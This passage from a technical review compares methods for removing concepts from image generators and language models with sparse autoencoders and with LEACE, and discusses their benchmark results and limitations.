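where u is the vector scaled to length 1 and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Suppose a dog image has a similarity of 0.8 to another dog and 0.7 to a cat, and τ is 0.1. The loss is then 0.31. If the similarity to the cat falls to 0.1, the loss is below 0.001. Each vector gives more weight to the parts of the image that the generator links to the concept's words, which keeps the background from dominating. SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder. In an ablation on a subset of the test, removal accuracy was 58 per cent for the ordinary SAE, 84 per cent with the new loss, 48 per cent with the new encoder and 96 per cent with both.

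The table gives results for removing objects, in per cent. SalUn is a method without a dictionary that retrains selected weights of the generator.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, according to *SAEmnesia* | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAeUron, according to Kim and colleagues | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
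| SAEParate | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

The two studies report different baseline figures, which changes how SAEmnesia compares with SAeUron. The SAEmnesia paper reports that its method beats SAeUron on every measure. In Kim and colleagues' figures, SAEmnesia removes much more of the target but does more damage to other objects and styles, and its lead on the average score shrinks from 9.2 points to 1.6. Different multipliers could produce this difference, since a stronger intervention usually removes more of the target but also does more damage.

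A harder version of the test is to remove one combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other subjects.

| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
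| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |

SAEParate does far better here, although Kim and colleagues had to adapt SAEmnesia to a task it was not designed for. For this version, SAEParate's training also treats each combination as a separate concept and pushes similar combinations, such as dogs in two different styles, especially far apart. In effect, this trains the SAE to form latents like the "blue square" ones that Leask and colleagues found in wide dictionaries. Such latents are ideal for deleting one combination, but deleting dogs altogether from the same SAE might require finding the latents for all 50 styles.

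All of these removals use negative multipliers, so they do not show that the whole concept sits in the chosen latents. SAEmnesia's loss trains the assigned latent to fire on its concept but does not directly stop other latents from carrying part of it. Zeroing the assigned latent and measuring how much of the concept remains would be a better test of whether training has gathered the concept in that latent. Labels also have to exist in advance. For a new concept, an operator can retrain the SAE or use the best available latent, as SAeUron already does. Similar concepts such as dogs and cats still interfere with each other in SAEmnesia, and its 70 assigned concepts are few compared with the 20,000 or more that a general-purpose vocabulary might need.

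### Adding the concepts that are missing

Some concepts have no latent to strengthen. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used photographs from ImageNet to train a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then used an automatic tool to give each latent the best-fitting name from a list. The latents covered 96 per cent of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73 and 55 per cent of two longer lists related to ImageNet, and 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words.

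These percentages are rough. The tool gives each latent one name, so a latent for sofas cannot also count for "couch", which makes coverage look too low. It also names every latent, even when the best name fits poorly, which makes coverage look too high. Still, having 14 times as many latents as listed concepts did not guarantee a latent for each one.

The proposed remedy, the concept-bottleneck SAE, is smaller than the original SAE. Kulkarni and colleagues keep the 30,000 latents that are best at matching a concept and steering towards it, delete the rest, and add one latent for each requested concept that is still missing. CLIP labels the images by estimating which concepts each one shows. Three losses train the new latents. The first trains them to repair the loss in reconstruction caused by the deletions, the second trains them to activate on their concepts, and the third trains them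 to output directions that the new encoder maps back to the same concepts.

On average, the new SAE scored 32 per cent higher on interpretability and 14.5 per cent higher on steering. For LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, most of the steering gain came from dropping weak latents.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original latents that stayed | 0.238 | 0.263 |
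| Added concept latents | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Whole new SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The added latents match their concepts best but steer less well than the original latents that were kept. Neither score measures removal or damage to other concepts, so it is unclear whether zeroing an added latent removes its concept. Pruning could even make removal less complete, because any part of the concept that was in a pruned latent must now be in another latent or in the reconstruction error.

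### Reserving a place in the network

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, train a network to put a concept in a known place, whereas an SAE has to find the concept wherever the network happened to put it. Their networks are very small, non-sparse autoencoders that represent a colour's red, green and blue values in four or five dimensions. For a labelled example of red, one term of the loss is 1 − z·v, where z is the activation scaled to length 1 and v is the direction reserved for red. Another term keeps the activations from bunching together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training colours (0.09 per cent) were labelled "red".

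Subtracting each activation's component along v raised the squared error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network output middle grey for every red. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white did not rise. Permanently deleting the reserved dimension's weights was less selective at first. It raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, because the network had also come to use that dimension for cyan. When training also pushed all other colours away from the dimension, deletion raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change it for cyan.

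This is the cleanest removal described so far, and it used five dimensions. But Fraser and Wielopolski chose the best of 60 training runs each time, and colour is an unusually orderly concept. The method also has to be built into the network's training, so it cannot be used to edit a finished model.

### Specialised training data

*Decoding Dark Matter* proposed training an SAE on a narrower range of text, which makes rare concepts more frequent in the training data without adding latents. Suppose a drug name appears once in 10 million tokens of general text but once in 10,000 tokens of medical text. By Anthropic's frequency rule, an SAE trained on general text would need about 10 million live latents to have a 50% chance of having a latent for the drug, while one trained on medical text would need about 10,000.

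The estimate holds only if the relevant frequency is how often the drug appears in the SAE's own training data. If the language model has seen the drug too rarely to represent it well, changing the SAE's training data will not help. Using a specialised language model avoids part of this problem. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* takes this approach with MAIRA-2, a radiology model.

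Specialised data does not guarantee coverage either. Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE missed 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts on lists drawn from its own training domain. Specialising can also shift splitting to the concepts in that domain. An SAE trained only on medical text has many more latents available for medicine, so it may divide "diabetes" as finely as a general SAE divides "dog". The useful comparison for removal would be to delete the same rare concept from a general SAE and a specialised SAE of equal width, then measure the side effects on both kinds of text.

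### Projecting the edit away from its neighbours

The edit itself can also change while the dictionary stays small. OrthoEraser, by Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, removes nudity and violence from image generators with an SAE of only 3,072 latents, four per dimension of the activation. It has four steps:

1. Find the latents that fire more often and more strongly on prompts with the unwanted concept than on matching prompts without it.
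2. Subtract their contributions, encode the result again, and note which other latents change most. These are the coupled latents.
3. Remove from the planned edit everything that lies in the span of the coupled latents' decoder directions.
4. Subtract three times what remains of the edit.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the unwanted latents contribute (4, 0) and one coupled latent writes along (0.6, 0.8). The planned edit has a component of 2.4 along that direction, which is (1.44, 1.92). Removing this component leaves an edit of (2.56, −1.92), which is at right angles to the coupled direction, so subtracting it doesn't change the activation along that direction. But it removes only 2.56 of the 4 units along the first axis. The projection improves isolation but makes the removal less complete, and the multiplier of three then compensates by overshooting. Shi, Wu and colleagues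 found remains of the unwanted content when the multiplier was below three, and the rest of the image began to drift when it was above three.

On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 5 after the edit. A common score for how well images match ordinary prompts barely changed, from 31.34 to 31.33. Violence was harder to remove, and the rate of violent images fell from 40.1 to 15.6 per cent.

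It is less clear that the projection is responsible for the improvement. The comparison without it, which suppresses the unwanted latents directly, has 17 detections, an image-text match of 30.87 and an image-quality score of 16.64. Shi, Wu and colleagues give exactly the same figures for SNCE, an earlier method by other researchers. The comparison may therefore repeat SNCE's results instead of testing OrthoEraser without step 3.

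### Detecting with the SAE and editing without it

In June 2026, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues argued in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that SAEs are good at finding concepts but bad at editing them. They tested four SAE methods on image generators: SAeUron, their own SAEmnesia, G-SAE (which also trains with labels), and an SAE for the fast generator SDXL Turbo.

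The main evidence is that edits with a typical multiplier pushed between 19 and 84 per cent of activation values outside the normal range, depending on the method. Some edited activations were about ten times as long as normal ones. The generator does not normally receive such activations, and the resulting images often contained grey blobs or broken textures. A vision-language model found such artefacts in 43 to 61 per cent of the edited images, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of the unedited ones. People were stricter than the model, finding artefacts in 91 per cent of SAEmnesia's output in a sample of 150 images, compared with the model's 40 per cent.

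The proposed alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the latents only to locate the concept. When one of them fires above its average on an image patch, the method replaces that patch's activation with one from a randomly chosen patch without the concept. Every activation then comes from the generator, and there is no multiplier to tune. The table gives results in per cent for each method with and without replacement.

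| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron with replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE with replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |

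Replacement greatly reduced the artefacts and mostly preserved styles better, though two of the three methods became slightly worse at removing the target. When SAeUron removed dogs, however, the images had almost as many artefacts with replacement as without it, and on SDXL Turbo neither version removed the target in more than 15 per cent of cases. Prompts designed to bring the target back still often worked. Under such an attack, SAeUron's removal accuracy fell to 28 per cent with replacement and 34 per cent without it.

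The latents also missed part of the concept. Replacing only the patches where they fired gave SAeUron a removal accuracy of 49 per cent. Replacing the neighbouring patches as well raised it to 85 per cent but lowered the accuracy for styles from 98 to 87 per cent. Even when using the latents for detection, the operator therefore has to choose between removing more of the concept and preserving other concepts.

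The case against editing through SAEs is strong for large negative multipliers, but *Look But Don't Touch* does not test zero ablation or gentler edits such as APP. SAeUron and SAEmnesia also replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so some of the harm could come from losing the reconstruction error. The other two methods edit the original activation, and their edited activations also fall outside the normal range, so the lost error cannot be the whole explanation. Replacement also needs patches without the concept to copy from. An object usually occupies only some patches, but a style covers the whole image, so there is nothing to copy from.

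Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE at an earlier stage, to clean the examples from which they compute a steering direction. A common way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of texts without a concept from the average of texts with it. This difference of means also picks up anything else that happens to distinguish the two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore select the k latents that separate the groups best, multiply their values by a factor m, and compute the direction from the altered activations. Since the reconstruction error stays in, the new direction is

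$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left(\bar f_j^{\text{pos}} - \bar f_j^{\text{neg}}\right) d_j$$

where v is the plain difference of means and f̄ⱼ is the average value of latent j in each group. With m = 10, whatever the chosen latents contribute counts ten times as much as before, while the rest of v stays. If splitting or absorption hides some latents from the selection, their part of the concept is therefore weaker in v′ but not lost.

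On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of steering by 2 to 16 percentage points for each of six behaviours, such as flattery and political speech. Each behaviour was tested on 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is one prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried many combinations of k and m, and the best one followed no clear pattern, so some of the gain may come from choosing it after seeing the results. They steered the model towards behaviours and did not try to remove any.

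### LEACE and the difference of means

A labelled concept can also be removed without a dictionary. The simplest way is to subtract each activation's component along the difference of means. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) finds the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. This property, called linear guardedness, holds when the edited activations have no covariance with the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that activations with and without the concept have the same average.

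*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ^{+1/2} is the inverse of its square root, or the pseudoinverse if Σ has no inverse. The formula first centres and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The matrix P then picks out the direction that covaries with the label, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is present or absent, this simplifies to

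$$x' = x - \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{+} v}\,v$$

where v is the difference of means. LEACE thus reads the concept along one direction and subtracts it along another, much like a latent with its encoder and decoder directions. Unlike a latent, it has no threshold and never stops firing. It needs labels only for fitting, and the finished formula works on new activations without them.

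The earlier example of absorption illustrates the difference. Half of the words start with S, a tenth of those are "short", and the SAE's "short" latent has fully absorbed "starts with S". In each pair of numbers, the first is the amount of "starts with S" and the second is the amount of "short".

| Word | Before | S latent deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start with S | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.05) |
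| Another word with S | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.05) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.95) |

Deleting the latent removes S from most words but leaves it in "short". LEACE gives every word, including "short", the same amount of S and barely changes the second number. Subtracting the component along the difference of means also makes the group averages equal, but "short" ends up with 0.41 units of S and the other S words with 0.51.

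LEACE also removes the concept only partly. The second numbers are now 0.05 for words that don't start with S and either −0.05 or 0.95 for words that do. The two groups have equal averages, so a linear classifier can't use these numbers to lower its average loss, but a classifier with two thresholds could still identify every S word. LEACE also gives words that don't start with S half a unit of the letter, whereas the SAE doesn't change them.

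In other cases, LEACE does nothing. If a concept's activations form a cluster at the centre of a ring of others, as in the earlier example with five clusters, both groups have the same average and there is no direction to remove. Averages can also match over the whole population but differ within subgroups. Suppose women score higher than men on some direction among nurses and lower by the same amount among professors. The differences cancel over the whole population, so LEACE leaves the direction in place, although a linear classifier trained on nurses alone could predict gender from it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes guardedness over the whole population from guardedness within each group of a task. It also points out that a linear score can still help rank people by the concept when the averages are equal.

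Correlated concepts are the main obstacle to removing one concept in isolation. If most nurses in the examples are women, the difference of means for gender contains part of "nurse", and erasing gender also weakens the profession. A variant called SPLINCE erases one label while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, which searches for the edit by training a classifier to detect the concept and a projection to hide it from the classifier.

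### Dictionaries compared with direct erasure

| Method | Labels | Completeness | Isolation | Unnamed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing ordinary SAE latents | To choose the latents | Misses pieces and exceptions nobody found | No change where the latents are silent | Can reveal them |
| SAE latents trained with labels | To train the SAE | High with negative multipliers, untested with zeroing | Good for separated concepts, weaker for similar ones | Only in the unlabelled latents |
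| Difference of means | To compute the direction | Equal group averages | Changes every activation, including correlated concepts | No |
| LEACE | To fit the formula | No linear readout over the whole population | Smallest average change for that guarantee | No |

Direct comparisons between LEACE and zero ablation of SAE latents are hard to find, and they would need a metric that is fair to both methods. A linear probe trained after the edit would favour LEACE, which is designed to stop such probes from recovering the concept, while a count of changed activations would favour the SAE. A fairer test would train a nonlinear classifier on the edited activations and also measure how well the model still performs on texts without the concept.

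Existing comparisons give stronger evidence for using labels than for doing without a dictionary. Supervised methods beat SAEs on RAVEL and at steering in AxBench. On UnlearnCanvas, SalUn was better than the unlabelled SAE at removing objects, according to both studies' figures. SAEParate, which also used labels, was slightly better than SalUn at removing objects and far better at removing single combinations of object and style.

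Methods that need labels can't remove a concept that nobody has thought to look for. LEACE, for example, can erase gender from a set of biographies only after someone has marked which ones are about women. An SAE trained without labels can reveal an unexpected concept through one of its latents, such as the one that fired on links to CSS files. An operator who finds such a latent can use the texts on which it fires as the first labelled examples, add cases it missed, and then remove the concept with LEACE or a difference of means instead of through the latent.
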